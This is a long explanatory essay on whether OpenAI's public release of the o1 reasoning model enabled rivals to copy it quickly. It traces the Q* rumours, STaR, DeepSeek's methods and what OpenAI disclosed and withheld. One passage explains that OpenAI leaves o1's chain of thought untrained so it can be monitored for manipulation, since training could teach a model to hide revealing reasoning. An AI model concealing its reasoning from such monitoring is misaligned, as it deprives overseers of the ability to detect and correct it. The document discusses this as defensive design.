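# Did o1's public release make its rapid copying possible, and would advances kept inside a lab be copied more slowly?

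## What o1 was, and how a release could trigger copying

OpenAI released o1, a large language model, on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely used reasoning model, which means that OpenAI had trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. This training made it much better than earlier models at hard problems in mathematics and programming. Within about four months, other companies had comparable models. One explanation is that the release itself made such quick copying possible, because it proved that the approach worked and let everyone look at the result. If that is right, a lab that kept an advance of the same size to itself might stay ahead for much longer.

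### Language models that work through a problem

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word (a token) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, which they call pretraining. Predicting plausible text is enough to answer many questions, but it can be a poor way to do arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Before the question, they put one solved problem about tennis balls as an example. The model replied 27 when the example gave only its answer. When the example included the working, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

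Those written steps are a chain of thought. They help because the model takes its own output as input, so once it has written the 3, it only has to add 3 + 6. The same model made both attempts with different prompts.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. It scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the model tries the apple problem sixteen times and gets it right four times. A simple program gives each attempt 1 point if the final number is 9 and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The variant that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of the right attempts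 more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions. If a habit such as rechecking the subtraction leads to more 9s, training strengthens that habit. If all sixteen attempts get the same score, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the developers need problems of about the right difficulty.

The name for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which appeared two months after o1 and acknowledged earlier uses of the idea in mathematics. The checking program replaces a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. (A process reward model scores every step, so it would mark "23 − 20 = 3" separately from the final 9.) A checking program leaves the model less room to score well with answers that merely look good, but it needs questions that a program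 can settle. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists code compilers, equation solvers and theorem provers as suitable checkers, and creative writing as an area that still lacks one. A checking program also gives no partial credit, so an attempt that reaches 3 and then slips on the addition gets the same score as a nonsensical answer.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Answering an arithmetic problem with just "27" takes a step or two of prediction, while writing out the sums takes dozens, because each extra token requires another pass through the network. A developer can also run the same question many times and take the most common answer. Both methods can improve accuracy, which developers had mostly done with larger models and more data.

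o1 brought these pieces together. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought had raised the score on a hard school mathematics exam to 74%, from 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o, but it withheld the details of the training and hid the raw chain of thought from users. By the end of January 2025 DeepSeek had published a comparable model together with its method. That month a group at Berkeley also put out NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025), under a title offering readers their own o1-preview (the early version of o1) for less than $450.

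### The claim

In response to Sky-T1, Nathan Helm-Burger described this kind of copying as a pattern in the history of engineering. He argued that once people know something is possible and have rough clues about how its makers did it, another group soon makes a shoddy version, especially if many people can play with the original. If there is a market, steady improvement then brings that version close to the original.

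A participant in a 2023 forum thread about Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, argued that information about unreleased models will leak anyway, and that in most cases the fact that something is possible is most of the secret. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar argument in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* (1954). He wrote that the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built at all. He estimated that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way there, and that other countries would need only a few years to cover the rest.

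These claims differ in strength. Helm-Burger's version relies on clues, and is stronger when there is public use and a market. In the stronger version, rivals mainly need to know that the result is possible, so an announcement would help them nearly as much as a release, and a credible leak not much less. Wiener and the forum participant, who both made the stronger claim, attached conditions to it. Wiener assumed that able scientists and suitable laboratories already existed all over the world. The forum participant thought the rule might hold for transformers, the network design behind most language models, and fail elsewhere. In some cases, the participant added, success presumably depends on a clever trick. Perhaps hundreds of clever people would then start looking for the trick after hearing of the result, but they would not know what it was.

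o1's release made the rapid copying possible only if the copies would have come substantially later without it. The appearance of rival models soon after the release is consistent with this, but equally consistent with rivals having already been at work and finishing at about the same time anyway. The forum participant acknowledged that, with so much excitement about AI, people might try the same things whether or not anything leaked.

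### What rivals can get from a release

The most general benefit is an existence proof, which gives evidence that something can be done but doesn't explain how. Wiener compared scientists to codebreakers, for whom the most important thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. A research director deciding how to use a limited stock of chips is in a similar position. Before o1, it was hard to know whether a disappointing experiment with reinforcement learning meant that the idea was bad or that the team had made a mistake. After o1, a mistake was the more likely explanation, so it made more sense to look for it and try again.

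A model's behaviour can also give clues to the method behind it. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was not working. Such observations favour some designs over others. Anyone can read some of them in an announcement, without a release, but putting a thousand carefully chosen questions to a model and studying the replies requires access to it.

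Rivals with access to a model can also train on its outputs. In distillation, they give the model many problems, keep the answers that prove correct, and train their own model to imitate them. This can be very cheap, but people who replied to Helm-Burger pointed out that a recipe that depends on outputs from an o1-like model cannot produce the first such model, and that it lets a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. OpenAI had also made distillation harder by hiding o1's raw chain of thought, which it said was partly for "competitive advantage". A final answer with a short summary gives an imitator much less to work with than the full reasoning.

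When customers want a released product, competitors also have a commercial reason to match it, even if they never doubted that it was possible. Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a similar effect called hype, which Cottier defines as attention combined with a belief that something is promising, for instance that it is worth replicating. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, but excitement rose massively only after people began to post demonstrations of what they had done with the model through OpenAI's interface. Cottier was very unsure whether this excitement changed what the leading labs decided to do.

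### Five levels of disclosure

A lab has more choices than releasing a model or hiding it. Another participant in the thread about Anthropic ranked the options by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, letting competitors find out, giving public demonstrations, and releasing with hype. When considering copying, it helps to leave out the first and to separate releasing a model from publishing its method.

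| Level | Proof that it works | Clues to the method | Outputs to train on | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to outsiders | None | None | None | None |
| Rumoured | As good as the rumour | Whatever leaks | None | Weak |
| Announced but unreleased | Good, if outsiders trust the results | What the lab chooses to show | None | Moderate: a product may follow |
| Released with the method withheld | Strong: users can check | From announcement and use | Yes, except what the lab hides | Strong |
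| Published in full | Strong: others can repeat the work | The method itself | Usually | Strong, though a free original leaves less to sell |

o1 was a release with the method withheld, and DeepSeek-R1 was published in full. For a result that stayed unknown to outsiders, Wiener offers a case from the Second World War. The same integral equation came up in three military projects, and secrecy kept the solution from passing between them. It took the equivalent of three independent discoveries, at a cost in time that Wiener put at six months to a year and probably considerably more.

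A model does not always stay as secret as its developer intended. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of a web page, apparently part of a planned product launch, for an unannounced Anthropic model. In the draft, Anthropic discussed the model's high running cost and its cybersecurity risks. A rival can learn from such material that a model exists and roughly what it is good at, but not much about how to build one. Within weeks, in April, Anthropic announced a preview of the model, Claude Mythos, and, as RTÉ reported, withheld it from general users because it was so capable of exploiting software flaws.

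### The three parts of the copying lag

The copying lag is the time between one lab getting a capability and another getting a comparable one. It consists of the time a rival takes to decide to try, to find a working method, and to build the model. Knowing that the capability is possible and having a commercial reason to pursue it mainly shorten the decision. Clues about the method shorten the search for it, and training on the first model's outputs can shorten both the search and the building.

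The history of GPT-3 shows how unequal these parts can be. It is covered in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), the wider study that includes Cottier's work on hype. The AI lab DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 outright, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier concluded that they were slow to decide because they had not grasped how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Across all the developers in the study, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise.

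Even at Meta, building the model was quick. By Cottier's figures, the OPT-175B project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and publication came four months later. The project therefore began well over a year after the GPT-3 paper. The delay reduced the cost of training, largely because chips had improved. The final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3.

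Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. The estimate does not separate the effect of insider knowledge from that of the paper and the excitement that followed. Rivals also had little searching to do, because OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper. With o1 they had to find a method themselves, and the GPT-3 case offers hardly any evidence on how long that takes.

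The lag begins when the leading lab has the capability, which may be well before anyone outside hears of it. Cottier estimates, for example, that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by about four months. A rival may also have started before the release. If it had already made its decision and done half its searching by then, a four-month gap between the release and the copy does not measure how long copying takes from scratch, and the release may have contributed little to the copy.

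### Why it matters for a lab's lead

Suppose a lab finds a method as important as o1's and keeps it secret. If rivals mostly wait for proof that a method works before committing people and chips, they might take years to start, when a public success would have led them to start within weeks. If they are already working on similar methods, secrecy gives the lab only the months they need to finish.

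A lead of a given length matters more if the secret method also speeds up research. If rivals take four months to copy the first advance, and the leading lab works three times as fast as they do throughout, it will do as much further research in that time as they would in a year. By then it may have a second advance that they know nothing about.

Cottier expects the spread of methods to affect who leads in AI, by how much, and how many developers are serious contenders. It isn't clear whether fast or slow copying is safer. Helm-Burger worried about fast copying because the makers of a cheap imitation may not take the inventors' precautions, which would then protect people only briefly. Slow copying would give a careful lab more time to make its system safe, but it would also give a careless lab more time with a capability that competitors and regulators didn't know to look for.

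## November 2023 to September 2024: the method was rumoured and no copy appeared

Outsiders heard about o1's forerunner almost ten months before they could use o1. On 22 November 2023, just after Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters and The Information reported that the company had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). No rival announced a comparable model until after o1's release in September 2024. If knowing that a result is possible is most of what rivals need to copy it, as Wiener and the forum participant thought, the rumour should have led to serious attempts to copy Q*. Whether it could have done so depends on how much outsiders learned from it and what rival labs were already doing.

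### What the press reported

An anonymous source told Reuters (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023) that the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when it had "vast computing resources". It performed only at the level of grade-school students, but the results had made researchers very optimistic. Palazzolo said in The Information (*Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*) that the model could solve problems it had not seen before, which was difficult for existing models. Reuters did not explain how the model worked, but the general idea soon circulated widely. Even the Marketing AI Institute, which is not a technical outlet, linked the reports to "test time computation" and to giving models more time to respond.

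Research directors at other labs had some reason to believe the story. The day before the board dismissed him, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that in the last couple of weeks he had been in the room for one of the four big advances in OpenAI's history. He later came close to confirming the story by calling it an "unfortunate leak", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*. But there was also reason to doubt it. Reuters had linked Q* to a letter of warning from staff to the board, but its reporters had not been able to see the letter. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* noted that later reporting had not connected the letter's concerns to Altman's dismissal. In July 2024, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* pointed out that eight months had gone by, that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o,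 and that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon".

Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) gave much better information that month. Its reporters had seen an internal document, and they reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. Two people described demonstrations earlier in the year in which the system answered difficult science and maths questions that no commercial model could handle. A source said that Strawberry was a form of post-training, meaning that OpenAI adapted a model after pretraining, and that it resembled a published Stanford method called STaR. OpenAI closely guarded the details even within the company. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, then reported that researchers hoped to launch it as soon as that fall.

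For most of the ten months, outsiders had little more than a name, a mention of grade-school maths and a hint about computing power. They had a published method to start from only in the last two months. Meta had taken more than two months to copy GPT-3, even with OpenAI's paper to work from.

### What outsiders guessed

Much of the early speculation started from the name Q*. In reinforcement learning, Q is the usual symbol for the reward a system can expect after taking an action, and A* is a classic algorithm for finding a path through a network of points. Two days after the first reports, Lambert (2023) suggested in "The Q* hypothesis" that OpenAI was having a model branch its reasoning into a tree of possible next steps, scoring each step with a process reward model, and then training the model on the scored steps. On this account, the large amount of computation would come from having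 AI do the scoring instead of people.

Understanding AI made a similar guess, that the method combined a language model with the kind of search DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to choose moves in Go. One clue was that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, who had built strong programs for poker and the strategy game Diplomacy. In June 2023 Brown had written publicly that he was looking for a general version of the search methods behind such programs, and that it might be worth having even if it made answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive.

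These guesses were right about the aim and the importance of reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but probably wrong about the design. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that the team had spent a lot of time on how to make a model notice its mistakes and try other approaches. He said that they then tried letting it think for longer, as a baseline, and those abilities emerged almost by themselves. OpenAI has not published the whole method, so some form of search may have played a part. But a rival that followed the popular guess would probably have built something more complicated than it needed.

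### What researchers had already published

STaR, the method that Reuters' source mentioned, was more than two years old. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a fairly small language model and a handful of worked examples. They had the model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, trained it on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and repeated this. If the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

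Zelikman and colleagues also showed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. The quantity it tries to increase is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the correct answer to problem i and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. The term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over many attempts. The apple problem, with four right answers in sixteen attempts, would add 0.25 to the total. Nothing in the formula depends on how good the written reasoning looks. This is very close to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although STaR simply discards wrong attempts, whereas the variant in DeepSeek-R1 makes them less likely.

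OpenAI had published work on a different approach, judging the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from May 2023, its researchers trained a process reward model to check solutions to hard maths problems, and found that checking every step worked better than checking only the finished solution. According to Understanding AI, this took human feedback on 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The author concluded that a model could not practise on the necessary scale until a computer could do the checking, so any breakthrough must have come in the few months since that paper. In June 2024, Google researchers addressed the cost of human labels in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*.

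The closest match to what followed came from DeepSeek. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the group-average form of reinforcement learning that the company later used for R1. The standard method needs an additional network to estimate that average, so omitting the network saved a great deal of memory and computation. The training raised a small model's score on competition-level maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. However, DeepSeek trained a reward model for this work instead of using a simple checking program (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025).

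In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues published a study of test-time compute. They found that a small model given extra computation for each question could beat a model 14 times larger on the kinds of problems the small model could already solve some of the time.

By the summer of 2024, a well-read researcher could have listed most of o1's ingredients, but nobody had published evidence that they would produce a very large improvement together. DeepSeek's gain of about five percentage points was useful, but it gave a research director little reason to move most of a lab's chips to reinforcement learning. OpenAI later reported a far larger gain for o1, on a different and harder exam.

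### How it looked from inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been working towards this for years. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, dates the first experiments with test-time compute to about 2020, and the serious development of reasoning to 2021. Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, showed some of the early tests at a company event in October 2024. When he asked GPT-3 to think first, without giving it a worked example, it solved some word problems that it otherwise got wrong.

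This trick was unreliable, and the model could not keep it up for long. Models also had very little text of this kind to learn from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo said that many people hoped reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning, as eventually happened with o1.

Not all of the o1 researchers expected the approach to work. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Brown said OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work, but that the path "was never clear" and much of the research failed. Hunter Lightman was less convinced at the start. Ilge Akkaya, who had been at OpenAI for five and a half years, said that for a long time the approach had not been obvious.

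Lightman changed his mind after one training run. The model scored higher on maths tests than any of the specialised systems the team had built, and its chains of thought differed from theirs in that when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach. He had doubted that a system predicting one token at a time would ever do this. Brown became convinced at around the same time, but neither gave a date.

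A test score and some pages of the model's reasoning had persuaded OpenAI's researchers, and nobody outside the company had either. Before o1's release, a rival would have had to get that result itself or commit people and chips without it. A rival could learn from press reports that OpenAI's researchers were excited, but the reports gave it almost no way to judge whether the excitement was justified.

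### Gwern's argument that simple methods can be hard to find

In November 2023 the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern argued that a rumour like the one about Q\* would not help competitors much, in a comment on *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, a forum post that collected theories about Q\*. Another commenter had predicted that other labs would soon catch up if Q\* was a simple application of reinforcement learning to language models, and thought DeepMind was better placed than OpenAI to find such things because it had more expertise.

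Gwern replied that a method can be simple and still take a long time to find. People had been trying to apply reinforcement learning to language models for years, and the published results had been a slow grind. The answer might turn out to be a tiny change to an equation, after which everyone would dig up obscure earlier papers and call it obvious. Gwern thought that this had happened with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and a technique called expert iteration, in which a system repeatedly learns to imitate improved versions of its own play. (The same technique inspired STaR.)

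According to Gwern, knowing that some kind of search or self-play worked was not very useful, because researchers already assumed that it had to work somehow. They lacked the details that stop training from becoming unstable or levelling off. Gwern compared this to a lottery, in which hearing that someone else has won doesn't help you to win. Experiments may not reveal the missing detail either, because neural networks often work fairly well even when their designers have made a serious mistake. A team can therefore spend a long time improving a broken method without realising it.

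DeepSeek was in a somewhat similar position in February 2024. It had a suitable algorithm and a modest improvement, but that improvement didn't show how much more was available. McGrew's account also supports the idea that working out the details takes time. While training o1, OpenAI already knew it wanted the model to use tools while reasoning, for example to run code. McGrew said this was obvious but difficult to implement, and took six months to finish and release in a later model, o3.

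Gwern's claim that everyone already knew the general approach would work is less convincing. Lightman and Akkaya were at the lab that succeeded, and even they had not been sure. Researchers may have agreed that reinforcement learning would help language models one day, but disagreed about whether a plain version applied to long chains of thought would help a lot and soon. The rumours did little to settle that disagreement, so the ten months are weak evidence of what clear proof that the method worked would have done.

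Gwern expected quick copying if OpenAI published something as informative as the GPT-3 paper, but much less if it published something like its GPT-4 report, which gave results and very little about the method. o1's release was closer to the GPT-4 report, yet comparable models followed within about four months. Gwern's argument therefore fits the period before the release better than the period after, unless rivals were already close or OpenAI revealed more than it had with GPT-4.

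### What rivals were doing

The most firmly dated evidence is DeepSeek's February 2024 paper, which shows that the company was using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning seven months before o1 came out. The work must have begun earlier, quite possibly before the Q* reports.

Google DeepMind had announced its interest in reasoning before those reports. In an October 2023 interview quoted by Understanding AI, its co-founder Shane Legg said that creative problem-solving would require language models to search through possibilities. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had described the Gemini model as combining strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. These statements and Google's 2024 work on scoring steps show that the company did not need the rumours to conclude that reasoning mattered. They don't show that it was training anything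 like o1, since search and step-by-step scoring are different approaches from plain reinforcement learning on long chains of thought.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. McGrew recalls that Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff, was among the people looking at GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI was starting its test-time compute experiments. Anthropic's founders would therefore have known of the idea, but they left before OpenAI developed it seriously. Lambert had heard in November 2023 that at least one large company, such as Google, Anthropic or Cohere, was building an enormous dataset from step-by-step scoring or similar AI feedback. There seems to be no public date for when either Anthropic or Google DeepMind started a reasoning-model project.

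One piece of hearsay suggests that some rivals were further behind than OpenAI thought. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck Shlegeris and Anders, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses what people at AI companies learn before outsiders do. In it, Shlegeris says that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months and was initially quite secretive about reinforcement learning with chain of thought, while wrongly assuming that the other companies knew about it. If so, those companies had not learned the central idea from press reports and industry gossip, even though Shlegeris also thinks that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. But the claim is only one sentence long and does not identify the companies or say when OpenAI believed this.

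### A prototype is not o1

Shlegeris gets the figure of ten months by counting from the first reports of Q* to o1's release. This treats Q* and o1 as the same thing, but in November 2023 outsiders had heard only of a system that could do grade-school maths. Three months later Shao and colleagues reported a score of 88.2% on a standard set of grade-school problems. Their model was arguably already a copy of Q* as Reuters had described it. The copying lag for o1 should be measured from when OpenAI had something about as good as o1, and that date is not public. Judging by the demonstrations Reuters described, OpenAI had a strong system some time in the first half of 2024, but outsiders can't tell how close it was to the finished model.

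OpenAI's own pace also counts against the view that rumour was not enough. It already had the prototype, the team and years of failed experiments to learn from, yet it took almost ten months after the Q* reports to release a model. Some of that time may have gone on safety testing and product work. Even so, a rival that believed the first report, started at once and worked as fast as OpenAI would have finished at about the time o1 came out, or later if it first had to find the method. The lack of a copy before September 2024 is therefore roughly what one would expect even if every major lab had started work as soon as it heard the rumour.

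## 12 September 2024: what OpenAI showed and what it withheld

The launch of o1 gave rivals the kind of evidence that the rumours had lacked. OpenAI published test scores, two graphs, a short statement about the training and several complete examples of the model's reasoning, and it let the public use an early version. It withheld nearly everything a team would need to repeat the training. Outside researchers spent the autumn trying to work out the rest.

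### What OpenAI showed

On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview and published scores for the full o1, which it did not release until December.

| Test (one attempt per question, except on Codeforces) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, an exam for the best US high-school mathematicians | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests with up to 10 submissions (percentile among human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
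| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

OpenAI gives GPT-4o's exam score as 12% in the main text but 9.3% in its detailed results. o1's score rose further with more attempts, to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on open-ended requests strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks.

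The two graphs plotted o1's exam accuracy against computation, one during training and the other at test time. Both used a logarithmic scale for computation, and accuracy rose smoothly in both. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a later essay, describes the test-time graph as a constant gain in accuracy for each step along that scale. If ten times the computation adds 20 percentage points, for example, going from 40% to 80% takes 100 times the computation. This is expensive, but the graphs probably persuaded research directors more than any single score would have, because a steady rise suggests that a lab can make further progress by using more chips, whereas a high score might come from a trick that works once.

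OpenAI attributed the results to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought, "in a highly data-efficient training process". It also printed several of those chains of thought in full. In the best-known example, the model has to decode a message, given only that "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step". Because each coded word is twice as long as the real one, the model tries taking every other letter. When this fails, it splits the code into pairs and looks for a rule that turns "oy" into T, the 20th letter of the alphabet. O and Y are the 15th and 25th letters. The model tries adding them, subtracting them, and taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 26. Several guesses later it takes the average, gets 20, and confirms the rule on the other pairs. While decoding the message, which says that there are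 three Rs in "strawberry", it miscounts the last word and keeps finding a letter left over, until it numbers the letters one by one.

OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), the Swedish edition of the announcement, also shows GPT-4o's attempt at the same puzzle, which ends with a request for more decoding rules.

Companies could get access to the model fairly easily. According to *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), programmers needed an account that had spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI. They paid for the hidden reasoning without seeing it, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens of it per request. At $60 per million tokens, that is at most $1.50 of reasoning per question, or $1,500 for a thousand questions. Users could see how long the model took, roughly how much it had written, and a summary of its steps. When one tester gave it a crossword,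 the summary included a note that two answers conflicted and that a different word might work.

The model's improvement was harder to see in ordinary use. Willison quotes Jason Wei, who had led the chain-of-thought study with the apple problem and later worked on o1 at OpenAI. Wei said it was not easy to find questions that GPT-4o got wrong and o1 got right, with answers he could grade.

### What OpenAI withheld

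OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the problems it used, how it scored the model's attempts, or the size of the model. The o1 System Card (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report that OpenAI updated in December, describes the data only as a mixture of datasets made in-house, private archives from partners, and public material, including "reasoning data and scientific literature". It mentions reinforcement learning but does not explain how OpenAI used it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *s1* that OpenAI's decision not to share its method led to many attempts to replicate the model.

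OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought, except in the printed examples. The reason it discussed at most length was safety. If the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI can read it for signs that the model is, say, manipulating a user. Training the model to keep its chain of thought polite or within company policy would spoil this, because the model might learn to leave out the revealing parts. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the chain of thought unaltered, but did not want to show it to users in that form. It said it had also weighed user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages.

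Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing others from training models on the reasoning, and disliked having to build software on a process that developers could not inspect. Lambert, who had guessed how Q* worked a year earlier, reported in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that OpenAI was sending cease-and-desist emails to users who tried to extract the hidden text. The safety argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought to look nice, but a weaker reason to hide it from every customer, including researchers who would tolerate some unpleasant text. The commercial motive therefore probably mattered a good deal.

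The safety argument also implied that OpenAI did not reward chains of thought for pleasing the reader, which was a clue to its method. But elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI described teaching o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought. Outsiders could not tell how OpenAI combined the two approaches.

### Four guesses at the method

That autumn, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter drew up a shortlist of possible methods in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, using the announcement, published papers, conversations with experts and rumours on social media. They took OpenAI's sentence about training to mean that the model learned from a limited set of problems with checkable answers and did all its extra thinking in the text it wrote. They also assumed that o1 was a single model and had not learned by copying experts' solutions.

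They described the aim of the training with a formula. If x is a problem and z is a chain of thought, training tries to increase

L = Σₓ log E_z[P(correct | x, z)]

The term in brackets is the chance of a right answer after the chain z. E_z averages this over all the chains the model might write, and the sum runs over all the training problems. The main difference from STaR's formula is the logarithm, which makes going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem count as much as going from 25% to 50% on an easier one. There are far too many possible chains to compute the average exactly, so a developer needs a way to find the ones worth learning from, and Rush and Ritter considered four.

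The simplest is guess and check, in which the model trains on its own attempts that a program marks correct, much as in STaR. Earlier papers had reported good results, and the method is easy to run at scale. But if a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, it wastes the other 999. Rush and Ritter also knew of no evidence that guess and check would teach a model to plan or to correct itself.

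Process rewards guide the model partway through its reasoning. A program can only check a finished answer, so developers estimate the value of an unfinished chain by having the model complete it several times. For example, the step "23 − 20 = 3" scores 0.875 if seven of eight completions from it reach the right answer, and "23 − 20 = 13" scores 0 if all eight fail. A process reward model learns to predict these scores, so developers don't have to run the completions every time. A language model that writes out its assessment can also judge the steps, in which case one model could do both the reasoning and the judging. Rush and Ritter pointed to a printed example in which o1 considers an answer and then writes, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." They doubted whether step-by-step scores would be enough to produce planning.

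Guided search treats reasoning like a game, in which each step opens up several possible next steps. A simple version keeps the few most promising partial chains and extends those. A more elaborate version, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses which step to explore next by computing

w/N + α√(ln M / N)

for each option, where N is how often the search has tried that step, w is how many of those tries succeeded, M is how often it has tried the step before, and α sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose α is 1 and M is 12. A step with six successes in ten tries scores 1.10, and a step that failed on both its tries scores 1.11, so the search gives the neglected step another chance. The model then trains on what the search found, which improves the next search. DeepMind's AlphaZero had shown how powerful this could be in games. For language it is complicated, and keeping track of all the branches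 is costly. Rush and Ritter also counted comments by OpenAI staff and rumours as evidence against it.

In learning to correct, developers take a chain that went wrong, search for a continuation that corrects it, and train the model on the whole text, including the mistake. For the apple problem, the text might contain the error 23 − 20 = 13, followed by a comment that 13 is too large, the corrected result of 3, and the final answer of 9. In another version, developers train the model on an entire search, including its dead ends, written out as one continuous text. The method would directly teach the behaviour in OpenAI's examples. But a model may learn to ignore the mistakes in the training text and just give the right solution, and those mistakes may not resemble the ones it makes itself. There was little evidence that the method worked on a large scale.

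### What the clues could settle

Outsiders could be fairly confident that OpenAI had used problems whose answers a program can check, because o1 improved most in maths and programming, where such checks are possible, and o1-preview had no advantage on some language tasks. All four methods need such problems, so this clue did not help outsiders choose between the methods, but a rival could use it to decide what data to collect.

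The phrase "data-efficient" was less helpful. It could mean that OpenAI needed few problems or little human labelling, but neither implies that the training was cheap. It did make the version of process rewards in *Let's Verify Step by Step* less likely, because that version relied on people to label the steps. Rush and Ritter also quoted an OpenAI researcher who said that a model could do better by honing its own chains of thought with reinforcement learning than by training on chains that people wrote. That fits any of the four methods, as long as the model generates the steps.

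The visible backtracking seemed to be evidence against guess and check, and for learning to correct or a search during training. However, the cipher example reads as one continuous text with the false starts left in, which made it less likely that o1 explored a tree of alternatives while answering. Brown said that the ability to notice mistakes had emerged almost by itself. Outsiders who believed him had reason to doubt that OpenAI had composed the corrections deliberately.

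Lambert and others argued about the test-time graph for months. At first, OpenAI seemed to have a setting that controlled how much the model thought, such as the number of alternatives to search through at each step. In December, Lambert described in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024) how the same graph could arise without such a setting. OpenAI could have asked each exam question many times, sorted the replies by length and calculated the accuracy for each length. If longer replies were right more often, the line would rise even though nobody had controlled how long the model thought. The graph therefore didn't show whether o1 used search.

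The evidence conflicted on whether o1 contained a separate judge. OpenAI had built learned scoring functions, using one to rank the 1,000 exam answers and another to help choose which programs to submit at an international programming olympiad. But o1 scored 74% on the exam with a single attempt and no ranking. Interconnects reported that an OpenAI representative had told developers o1 was a model and "not a system", although Lambert thought this might not be the whole story.

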